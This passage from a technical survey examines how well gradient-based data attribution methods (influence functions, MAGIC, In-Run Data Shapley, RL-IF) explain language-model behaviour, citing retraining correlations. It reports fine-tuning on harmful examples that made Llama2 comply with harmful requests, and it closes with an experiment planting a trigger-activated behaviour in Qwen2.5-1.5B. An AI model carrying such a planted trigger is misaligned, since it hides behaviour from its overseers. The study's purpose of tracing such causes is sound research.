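Choe and colleagues correctly call their scores data valuation, because leave-one-out is a semivalue. But a developer can't read the scores as shares of a total. Better gradients would not change this, because even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not be such a share.

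### Reported failures on language models

Several studies have found that gradient scores also do badly at the simpler task of finding the data responsible for a behavior. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples had caused the change. For a harmful reply, two influence-function methods and plain gradient comparison ranked a harmful training example first between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a random choice. Ranking examples by the similarity of their internal representations put a harmful example first 98 percent of the time. On Mistral-7B, the gradient methods reached 10 to 21 percent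 and representation similarity reached 96 percent.

Li and colleagues suggest three causes: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and that changing a model's weights doesn't always change its behavior. The third is less convincing as stated, because the influence formula multiplies the change in the weights by the validation gradient and so estimates a change in loss. The loss on one reply may still be a poor measure of how often the model complies. Redundancy could be another cause. If 19 harmful examples do nearly as much damage as 20, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so even an exact leave-one-out score might not rank them first.

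The gradient methods did much better on a set of arithmetic problems, where they matched a test problem to a training problem of the same type at least 94 percent of the time, but representation similarity, a simpler method, reached 100 percent. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers data selection, toxicity filtering and tracing facts, found that no attribution method was best on every task. On some tasks, simpler tools such as a language model that classifies text did as well or better. The filtering task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods became much less accurate when the ordinary data included safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.

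Finding related data and predicting the result of retraining are different tasks. Jiao and colleagues chose practical tasks partly because the LDS requires hundreds of retrainings. Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two approaches by training GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. They then examined only the test cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

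Of the three gradient methods, K-FAC was the best at finding the removed sentences for all four grammatical patterns, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the worst. The share of removed sentences among the ten highest-scoring sentences reached 86 percent for phrases like "there are few cars" but only 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100 percent on the reflexives but was worse than the best gradient method on two of the other three patterns. For facts, no gradient method exceeded 35 percent.

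These low scores may partly reflect how language models learn. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences may make the model more likely to answer "Paris", even though they don't state the fact. The experiment removed sentences only as a group, so it can't show whether their individual scores were right.

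### Repairing the estimates

One proposed repair is to approximate the curvature more accurately. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores, and that most of K-FAC's error came from the part that EK-FAC corrects. The correction takes one more pass through the training data. But their evidence comes from small networks trained on 1,797 images of digits, and Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the same correction on language models.

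Another repair is to match the formula to the optimizer. Formulas that follow the training steps usually assume ordinary gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and scales each weight's update separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for AdamW whose compute, like the older formula's, grows in proportion to the number of training steps. They tested it by removing one example from one update and repeating the rest of the run. The new formula was much more accurate than the older one, but its errors grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. On Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at a rate 12 times as high.

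The most thorough fix is to differentiate through the entire training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the final validation loss as a function of the weight given to each training example. Its algorithm starts from the gradient of that loss at the end of training and works backward through every update. At each update, it calculates how much the examples in that batch affected the final loss, then carries the derivative back to the previous step. This gives the exact first-order effect of each example in that run, without approximating the Hessian or assuming that training converged.

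MAGIC takes three to five times the compute of one training run for each validation target. For a single target on a small image classifier, it was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but those methods can score many targets with little extra work. A developer who wants to explain one behavior may need only one target. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single backward pass can handle any weighted sum of targets, such as the average loss over a whole test set. The target must be differentiable, so a developer would replace the flattery rate with something like the average log-probability of flattering replies. Chen and colleagues also developed ways to approximate separate scores for many targets from a few backward passes, and tested them on a language model with 92 million parameters.

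Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1 percent of the data and retraining with the same seed and data order. This suits MAGIC, which describes one particular run, better than methods that estimate an average over runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried it on longer runs, training small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The rank correlations with retraining in these studies were:

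| Model and training | Data removed | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | One example from one update | Gradient-descent formula | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| | | AdamW formula | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example from one update | Gradient-descent formula | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| | | AdamW formula | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuning with LoRA | Random 1% | TRAK, EK-FAC | About 0 |
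| | | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| 152 million parameters, 100 steps | 48 random subsets | Gradient similarity, one checkpoint | About 0 |
| | | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86 million parameters, full run | 12 random subsets per seed | MAGIC with clipping | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The Gemma result shows that gradients can predict the results of retraining almost perfectly in a short fine-tuning run, so the older methods did poorly on that run because of their approximations. The last row shows that exact differentiation can also fail. Over the 30,518 steps of the full run, the derivative grew by at least 0.4 percent per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and nearly half of the scores overflowed. Lee and colleagues limited the derivative's size to keep the scores finite, but the scores then predicted retraining poorly. Twelve subsets are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they rule out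 one near 0.97. At the same model size, the correlation was already about zero in a 400-step run with smaller batches.

MAGIC's scores also depend heavily on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer and scored the same blocks of text again, the new scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds to predict how a new model would behave. If the correlation between scores from two seeds were 0.05, the averages from two separate sets of 20 runs would have a correlation of only about 0.5, and each set would take the compute of 60 to 100 extra training runs.

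### Removing many examples at once

To value a whole dataset or environment, a developer would have to add up the scores of everything in it. That sum is a first-order estimate, which is accurate only for small changes, and removing that much data is a large change. Even MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share of removed data from 1 to 20 percent.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used EK-FAC to find the documents that made the language model Pythia-160M produce toxic text. Training without the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent, but worsened perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by 21 percent. Penalizing individual high-scoring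 tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The gradients therefore contained useful information about toxicity that the document scores had obscured.

Lee and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy when they deleted whole types of arithmetic data. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. Yet the worked examples' average score was close to zero, because many had large positive scores and about as many had large negative ones. A developer who added up the scores would have concluded that the worked examples hardly mattered. The scores and the deletion don't measure quite the same thing, however, because the scores covered 100 training steps and the deletion lasted for eight passes through the data.

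## Computing Shapley values during a single training run

A training run consists of many small updates, each computed from one batch of examples. In-Run Data Shapley divides the improvement from each update among the examples in its batch, then adds up each example's shares over the whole run. Each update changes the loss only slightly, so a short formula gives the examples' Shapley values for that update, and the developer has to train the model only once.

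*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, which introduced the method, argues that in-run values are also more relevant than estimates from retraining. Retraining measures what an example contributes on average to many models that nobody will use, but a developer usually wants to explain the one model they deployed. In-run values describe that model's training, without randomly sampling subsets of the data.

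### Dividing up one update

Let w_t be the model's weights before update t, and let g_i be the gradient on example i. The utility of any subset S of the batch is the amount by which the validation loss would fall after an update that used only S:

$$v_t(S)=\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)-\ell_{\text{val}}\Big(w_t-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i\Big)$$

All values here are positive for helpful data. The paper's formulas have the opposite sign because they define utility as the loss after the update minus the loss before it, but its text matches the convention used here and calls harmful data "negatively valued".

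An example outside the batch can't affect the update, so its value for that update is zero. By the linearity axiom, an example's value for the run is the sum of its values over all the updates that used it. By the efficiency axiom, the values for one update add up to the fall in validation loss from that update, so the values for the whole run add up to the total fall.

The first-order formula uses the gradient estimate of a single update's effect, which makes the utility additive. Each example's value is then

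$$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i$$

This is the TracIn score, computed at every update instead of at a few saved checkpoints. The second-order formula also includes the curvature of the validation loss, H:

$$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B}g_j$$

where B is the batch. Curvature gives every pair of examples a joint effect, and the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally between the two.

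Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its validation loss is 64(1 − w)². A batch contains two training examples, and each adds 0.5 to w. Updating on either example alone lowers the loss from 64 to 16, and updating on both lowers it to 0. Whichever example is added first therefore reduces the loss by 48 and the other reduces it by 16, so each has a Shapley value of 32, the average of the two. The first-order formula multiplies a slope of 128 by a movement of 0.5, which gives each example 64 and a total of twice the real improvement. The second-order formula subtracts 32 from each and gives the exact values because this loss is quadratic.

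The paper suggests that the curvature term lowers the value of an example that has many copies in the training set. But the formula sums only over the current batch. The paper's main experiment used batches of 16 texts from a run of about 320,000, so two copies of a text would almost never be in the same batch.

In both formulas, examples interact at most in pairs, so a dataset's value for an update is the sum of its examples' values. A developer can therefore compute the examples' values once and add them up by text, seller or source.

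### Getting every dot product from one backward pass

The formulas need a separate gradient for each example, but normal training computes only the gradient of the whole batch. Running backpropagation on one example at a time would make training many times slower. The paper avoids this slowdown with a technique called the ghost dot product.

Like LoGra, the technique uses the fact that a layer's gradient is the product of two shorter vectors, the layer's input a_i and the gradient at its output b_i. For inputs with a single token, the dot product of two such gradients is

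$$g_i\cdot g_{\text{val}}=(a_i\cdot a_{\text{val}})\,(b_i\cdot b_{\text{val}})$$

The gradient of a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million entries, while the two vectors have 3,840 in total. Backpropagation already produces both vectors.

The method adds the validation text to the training batch and runs one backward pass on the combined loss. The loss on one example doesn't depend on the others, so this pass gives every example its own a and b. The method builds the weight update from only the training examples' a and b, so it doesn't need a second pass. The second-order formula needs one extra backward pass to account for curvature.

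| Training GPT-2 small on one A100 GPU | Texts per second | Time relative to normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.2 | 1 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 | 1.08 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 | 2.2 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 | 18 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 | 42 |

(The paper says that the ghost methods are more than 30 times as fast as computing separate gradients, but its own figures give 17 and 19 times.)

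The ghost method becomes less efficient for long texts. To compute the dot product for two texts, it compares every token of one with every token of the other, so the computation grows with the square of the length. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that estimates this computation for each layer and constructs the full gradients wherever that takes less. By the paper's storage formula, the vectors for the GPT-2 layer above take less memory than its gradient only for texts shorter than 614 tokens. The threshold is higher for the wider layers of large models, but a rollout with tens of thousands of tokens could still exceed it.

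### Results on the Pile

The main experiments in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* used GPT-2, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and web crawls. An early version reports that the first-order formula predicted the loss change from one update with an error below 10 percent, and the second-order formula with an error below 4 percent. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 instead reports a rank correlation above 0.94 for the first-order formula and no notable improvement from the curvature term.

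The ICLR version also compares the values themselves with Monte Carlo estimates from 1,000 orderings of the 16 texts in one batch. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest the training run used, and 0.79 at a rate about eight times as high. These tests show that the formulas are accurate for a plain gradient step, but the training run used AdamW, which makes different updates.

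To find harmful data, the researchers trained GPT-2 for 20,000 updates, which covers about 320,000 texts. About 16 percent of the texts had negative second-order values. After removing these, they trained a new model, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25 percent fewer updates. First-order values gave a similar reduction, and influence functions gave a slightly smaller one. These reductions don't account for the 20,000 updates needed to compute the values, so they are useful mainly to a developer who will train on the data again. Some of the worst texts were blank space or strings of meaningless digits, which a simple filter could also have caught. Others looked normal, and the researchers suggest that these scored badly because they differed from the validation texts.

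In another test, the researchers took a text from the training set and had GPT-4 write versions of it that were less and less similar. They used each version as the validation text and checked where the original ranked among the 320,000 training texts. The table shows the average ranks over three originals:

| Validation text | First-order | Second-order | Influence function | BM25 keyword search |
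|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32 | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 146 | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

For a story about a violinist who discovers jazz, the method gave a high rank to a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, although the two texts share almost no wording. The paper concludes that the owners of training data deserve compensation even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks suggest the method detects more than shared words. But payment depends on how much a text contributes, and a text can rank 142nd out of 320,000 while contributing almost nothing.

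At the simpler task of finding training texts from the same part of the Pile as the validation texts, keyword search beat the second-order values on 11 of the 16 parts. The second-order values beat influence functions on 15.

None of these experiments compares in-run values with Shapley values from retraining. The paper's closest test uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 percent of them mislabeled, and scores each method by the probability that it ranks a mislabeled image below a correctly labeled one. Guessing would score 0.5. In-run values scored 0.68, retraining-based Shapley values 0.58 and KNN-Shapley 0.76. But the retraining estimate used only 1,000 training runs, enough for about one ordering of the 1,000 images. Its low score is probably due to sampling error, so the test doesn't show which method is closer to the true values.

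### A version for Adam

Adam and its variant AdamW move each weight in proportion to its momentum (a running average of past gradients), divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapt the first-order formula to these updates:

$$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot\frac{c_1m_{t-1}+c_2g_i}{\sqrt{s_{t-1}}+\epsilon}$$

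Here m is the momentum, s is the average of the squared gradients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual settings, c₁ and c₂ are about 0.9 and 0.1 after the early updates. The formula ignores the current batch's effect on s, so each example's part is again a dot product and the ghost method still works. With the ghost method, GPT-2 small trained at 95 percent of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. Computing a separate Adam update for each example cut the speed to 28 percent and used two and a half times the memory.

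The approximation that makes the ghost method possible is least accurate at the start of training. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with those from the exact formula overall, but at only 0.75 during the first ten updates.

The momentum term, m, is also a problem because it is the same for every example in the batch. Momentum would have moved the weights even without the batch, so an example with a gradient of zero can get a nonzero value, which violates the null-player axiom. The formula also counts the momentum 16 times in a batch of 16. Subtracting m would solve both problems without changing the ranking within a batch. However, only about a tenth of an example's gradient affects the update for its own batch. The rest enters later updates through the momentum, and the corrected formula wouldn't credit the example for that part.

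Ding and colleagues report several correlations to show that the original formula, which assumes plain gradient steps (SGD), fails for Adam. They come from different comparisons:

| Correlation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Adam formula and measured effects of single Adam updates |
| 0.84 | SGD formula and measured effects of single Adam updates |
| 0.74 | SGD formula, according to the paper's introduction, with no matching experiment |
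| 0.11 | Scores from a run trained with SGD and scores from a separate run trained with Adam |
| 0.06 | Truncated Monte Carlo values from retraining with SGD and from retraining with Adam |

The abstract cites 0.11 as evidence that SGD-based estimates diverge from true contributions under Adam, but 0.84 is the relevant figure for a developer who applies the SGD formula to an Adam run. The two lowest correlations come from comparing separate training runs, and Ding and colleagues don't report how well two runs with the same optimizer agree. In Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 experiment, Shapley values estimated with different random seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.04. So the 0.06 could be mostly noise and doesn't establish that the value of data depends strongly on the optimizer.

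The Adam formula did well in a paraphrase test with DistilGPT-2, a small language model. When the validation text contained part of the original, the original's average rank among about 1,000 training texts was 3.4 with the Adam formula and 166 with the SGD formula. The SGD result is surprisingly bad, because that formula ranked the original first out of 320,000 in the same kind of test on the Pile. The difference may have more to do with the model or the implementation than with the optimizer.

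In a removal test, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was 88.8 percent after removing the lowest-valued 10 percent of the training data and 87.0 percent after removing a random 10 percent. When they removed 20 percent, the difference shrank to 0.35 percentage points, or about 3 of the 872 test sentences. They also ran a version with SGD, but used SGD both to score the data and to retrain the model, so the experiment doesn't test whether SGD scores select the wrong data for a model trained with Adam.

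### Why one-step effects say little about retraining

The correlation of 0.99 with measured effects applies only to single updates. In-Run Data Shapley calculates the utility of a subset S at each update by starting from the weights that training on the full data produced, regardless of which examples S leaves out. The paper describes the sum of these utilities as the loss change over a run that uses only S, but a real run on S would go through different weights.

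The model with one weight shows how much this matters. Suppose that the training data consists of three identical examples, used one per update. Each moves the weight halfway to 1, so the loss falls from 64 to 16, then to 4, then to 1:

| | First example | Second example | Third example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-run value | 48 | 12 | 3 | 63 |
| Shapley value from retraining | 21 | 21 | 21 | 63 |
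| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The in-run values here are the exact one-step effects, yet the first example gets 16 times the value of the third only because it came earlier. Retraining would end with a loss of 4 instead of 1, whichever one of the three is left out. If the examples belonged to different sellers, each paid their example's in-run value, the sellers would receive 48, 12 and 3 for identical data.

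With one example per update, Gradient Shapley would record these same numbers for a single ordering. Averaging over runs with different data orders would give each example a value of 21, but each additional order requires another full training run. The opposite error can also occur, where an example that only prepares the model to learn from later ones gets no credit for their success. This could be a serious problem for environments whose effects combine.

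In the Pile experiment, general web pages had positive Shapley values for a mathematical validation text during the first few updates, then negative values, and finally values near zero. The paper takes this as evidence that general text teaches a model the basics of language early on. That is plausible, but the loss also falls fastest at the start of training, so almost any text used then can be credited with more improvement.

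One-step values are better suited to deciding which examples to use in the next update. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on general instructions to improve its summaries of conversations. At each update, they dropped the half of the batch whose gradients aligned least with those on the target task. Ranking the examples separately for each layer gave a final perplexity of 5.11 on the target task, compared with 6.31 for training on everything (lower is better). The comparison doesn't include dropping a random half, so part of the gain could come from using less of the unrelated data.

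### Following an effect to the end of training

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would happen if the developer removed an example from one update and then repeated the rest of the run with the same batches. The final validation loss would rise by about

$$\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}(w_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]g_i(w_t)$$

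where w_T are the final weights and H_k is the curvature of the training loss on batch k. Each factor in the brackets describes how a later update shrinks or amplifies the change. In the example with three identical examples, each later update halves the change that an earlier one made, and the formula gives 2 for every example. The true effect of removing one is 3, so the formula is too low, but it correctly treats the three alike.

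Everything in the formula except the validation gradient is independent of the validation text. Wang and colleagues combine these parts into one vector for each training example, which they call its data value embedding. They compute the embeddings backward from the end of training, approximating the curvature with products of gradients:

$$e_i=\eta_t g_i-\eta_t\sum_{z\ \text{used later}}(g_z\cdot g_i)\,e_z$$

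An example therefore loses influence when later examples have similar gradients, since they would have taught the model much the same thing.

Data value embeddings let the developer choose what to explain after training. In-Run Data Shapley needs the validation gradient at every update, so the developer has to choose the validation texts in advance. If users discover after release that a model flatters them, the developer can't compute exact in-run values for the flattery without repeating the run. The developer could approximate the values from saved checkpoints, but the result may depend heavily on which checkpoints were saved. With the embeddings, the developer needs only the final model's gradient on some flattering replies and one dot product per training example.

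A developer who uses In-Run Data Shapley could instead track many possible behaviors from the start. A single total score needs only the combined gradient of the validation texts, however many there are, but a separate score for each behavior adds at least one text per behavior to every batch. With the paper's batches of 16, tracking ten behaviors would increase the text processed by more than 60 percent, but with batches of several thousand the increase would be almost nothing. The harder part is that the developer would have to think of tracking the flattery before seeing it.

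For the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, trained on 1 percent of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes after random projection. Wang and colleagues computed them at 668 texts per second, 16 times as fast as LoGra prepares its compressed gradients. This speed excludes the work of saving gradients during training, which is small if the developer plans for it but otherwise requires another training run.

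Using data value embeddings, Wang and colleagues also found that texts from the beginning of training had a large influence on the final Pythia model. Influence then dropped and stayed low for a long time before rising gradually toward the end. They tested this by selecting better training batches during only part of the run. Doing so only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked nearly as well as selecting batches throughout. Selecting them only during the first 4 percent of training gave about half the improvement.

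A training text's value can depend more on when it appears in training than on its content. After one pass through the data, a text about the history of war had the highest value for a passage about a military video game, even though the training data also contained an exact copy of the passage. The copy had appeared during the period of low influence. It ranked first after the second and third passes.

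The accuracy of the embeddings is less impressive. Wang and colleagues compared them with retraining only for a small network trained with SGD to recognize handwritten digits, where the rank correlation was high. Their language-model experiments used the SGD formula in place of one for Adam. That formula predicted retraining poorly when Deng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B.

Even Deng and colleagues' AdamW formula loses accuracy over a long run. In a small digit classifier, it ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few updates remained. Over the whole run, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.21 at 0.001. A developer therefore has to choose between estimating a short-term effect accurately and estimating the effect they care about less accurately. For choosing training data in this classifier, looking 25 updates ahead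 worked best at a learning rate of 0.0001, 10 at 0.001 and 5 at 0.01.

### Models with more than a billion parameters

The largest model in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* has 410 million parameters, and Ding and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2 small. But the basic calculation works on much larger models. Liu and colleagues computed gradient dot products for Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs and compressed gradients. With the 110-billion-parameter model, they processed 6.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second. At that speed, scoring a billion tokens at one checkpoint would take about 310 GPU-hours. An in-run method could share most of this computation with training.

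Checking the scores is harder, and *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers rely partly on practical tasks instead of retraining. Liu and colleagues did run retraining tests on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B. For each model, they removed 50 training sequences one at a time and measured the change in loss on 64 validation sequences. On GPT-2, the AdamW formula had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the measured changes, slightly above the 0.83 for MAGIC, and took less time. For all three models, a compressed version of the formula became more accurate when it kept more of each gradient.

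These are still easy conditions for a formula that follows the training steps, because each run used only 512 short sequences in batches of 32, and errors had little time to build up over 16 updates. The formula also estimates leave-one-out effects, so even a perfect score would not validate Shapley values at this scale. Liu and colleagues' library can record gradients inside a reinforcement-learning run without changes to the training code, but all of their retraining tests used fixed text.

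## How well attribution works in reinforcement learning

Researchers developed gradient scores and in-run values for training data that doesn't depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, removing one rollout changes the next update and also every later rollout, because a slightly different model produces them.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the optimization effect and the sampling effect. Suppose a grader mistakenly rewards flattery. The optimization effect is the change caused by training on one flattering rollout, which might raise the model's flattery rate from 10 to 11 percent. The sampling effect comes from the rollouts that follow. The next 100 will contain 11 flattering replies on average instead of 10, and the grader will reward the extra one too, which raises the rate again.

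Retraining captures both effects, because the retrained model generates new rollouts. A score calculated from a single run either includes an estimate of the sampling effect or omits it.

### How rewards set the size of a gradient

How hard an update pushes a rollout's probability up or down depends on the rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the expected reward. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a second model called the critic predicts the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, has no critic. Instead, the model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

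$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose that a model attempts a task eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum of squared advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Any group with mixed results gets the same total, and a group with equal rewards gets nothing. The scale of the rewards makes no difference, so a grader that gives 0.01 for a success has the same effect as one that gives 100. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, points out that the gradient of a training step therefore tends to grow with the number of groups whose rewards vary, whatever the model is learning from them. A score that depends on the size of the gradient may mostly detect variation in rewards.

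Normalization also makes each rollout's advantage depend on the rewards of the others in its group. If the developer removed the only success from a group of eight, the other seven would have equal rewards, so their advantages would become zero and they would no longer contribute to the gradient. A gradient score that holds the advantages fixed counts only the successful rollout's own contribution and misses the loss of the other seven.

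### Scoring rollouts within one round

PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and making several updates on it. The data is fixed within each round, so there is no sampling effect to estimate. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each record only for its effect within its own round. A record is a single action in a control task or a complete reply from a language model.

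The score is the dot product of two gradients, as in TracIn. The first is the gradient of the PPO objective on the record, and the second is the gradient of a target, which can be the log-probability of a particular action or a stand-in for the model's expected total reward. Hu and colleagues calculate the stand-in by multiplying the log-probability of each action in the round's own data by that action's advantage, then averaging the results. To save time, their filtering method calculates the gradients only at the start of the round.

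If the round were a single plain gradient step, this score would be that step's first-order In-Run Data Shapley value, apart from a factor of the learning rate. Real rounds have many steps, and Hu and colleagues don't present their scores as Shapley values.

The scores helped diagnose problems in training. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a small grid, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates. Many of these estimates had the opposite sign from more careful ones based on repeated simulations, so the agent was learning to repeat bad moves or avoid good ones.

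Hu and colleagues then removed harmful records before each update. Across six navigation, driving and control tasks, this method needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match the performance of standard training. Removing records at random was worse than removing none. They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the data and cut total training time to roughly a quarter.

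A record's effect within one round can differ from its effect on the final model. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful in the short term but improved the agent several rounds later. The one-round scores also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, meaning they don't predict what would happen if the developer removed a record and trained to the end.

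### Following a sample across rounds

RL-IF estimates that longer-term effect. It asks how the final model would change if the developer removed one sample from one update and then repeated the rest of training, collecting new rollouts along the way. Removing the sample shifts the weights by its gradient times the learning rate, divided by the batch size. RL-IF then carries this shift forward through every later update:

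$$\Delta_j=(I-\eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}g_x\,(s_x\cdot\Delta_0)$$

Here Δ_j is the shift after update j of a round, Δ₀ is the shift at the start of that round, η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and H_j is the average curvature of the loss on the batch. For each sample x in the batch, g_x is its gradient and s_x is the gradient of its log-probability under the model that collected it.

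The first term is the optimization effect, in which each later update shrinks or amplifies the shift, as in training on fixed data. The second term is the sampling effect. The product s_x · Δ₀ is how much more or less likely the shifted model would be to collect sample x, and the formula gives x's gradient that much more or less weight. This term is zero in the round where the removal happens, because the model had already collected that round's data.

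At the end, RL-IF multiplies the remaining shift by the gradient of the target. The calculation can also run backward from the end of training, which scores all samples in one pass.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on Ant and HalfCheetah, two tasks in which a simulated robot learns to run. They trained for two rounds and chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples. They removed one subset at a time and retrained 32 times without it, collecting new rollouts in the later round. The table shows the LDS, averaged over three seeds:

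| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn on Ant and somewhat better on HalfCheetah, but correlations this low have limited uses. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a developer who used RL-IF to guess which of two random subsets had the larger effect would be right about 56 or 57 percent of the time. That may be accurate enough for filtering many samples, where a slight advantage adds up, but not for setting a data owner's payment or concluding that a particular group of rollouts caused a behavior.

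Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the retrained models. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between retrainings, so the true correlation could be higher. But they averaged 32 retrainings for each subset, so noise alone would limit a perfect method to a correlation of 0.2 only if the variance between retrainings on the same subset were nearly 800 times the real variance between subsets. That isn't impossible, because random subsets of this size may be almost interchangeable.

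### Why ignoring the sampling effect made no difference

On both tasks, the scores with and without the sampling effect predicted the results of retraining equally well. The conditions favored this result because only the second round could contain different rollouts, the learning rate was low, and a penalty kept each new policy close to the previous one. Removing some samples from the first round therefore had little chance to change what the agent did in the second.

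RL-IF also estimates only part of the sampling effect. In practice, it measures how a change in the weights affects which action the agent chooses in a given state, but not which states the agent reaches. The estimated part turned out to be small, and the omitted part could be one reason both versions predicted retraining so poorly. The omission may matter more for a language model that works as an agent, because one different command early in a rollout can change everything the model sees afterward.

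On FrozenLake, the sampling effect seemed to matter. Liu and colleagues removed single samples and used 256 retraining runs to measure the resulting changes. RL-IF's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with these changes when they included both the sampling and optimization effects, and 0.46 with the optimization effect alone. TracIn's correlation was 0.54. The two lower figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking is uncertain.

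Liu and colleagues point to FrozenLake's flatter loss and its learning rate, which was 50 times as high as in the other two tasks. The learning rate is the more convincing reason, since their theoretical upper bound on the sampling effect grows with the learning rate but doesn't shrink as curvature rises. Their theory also predicts that the sampling effect will stay modest over many rounds, assuming the learning rate falls steadily to a tenth of its initial value by the tenth round. With a constant learning rate, the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

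Another experiment held all later rollouts fixed, which eliminated the sampling effect. RL-IF's scores then agreed closely with the true effects of removing single samples, even five rounds later, while TracIn's agreed only over one round. The formula therefore seems to handle the optimization effect well, but predicting a run in which the model collects new data is harder.

### Looking for the cause of a planted behavior

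Nautiyal tested gradient scores by training a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to show a behavior with a known cause. The model learned to give a meaningless response to a meaningless trigger. A short supervised warm-up introduced the association, and GRPO then strengthened it. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for showing the behavior.

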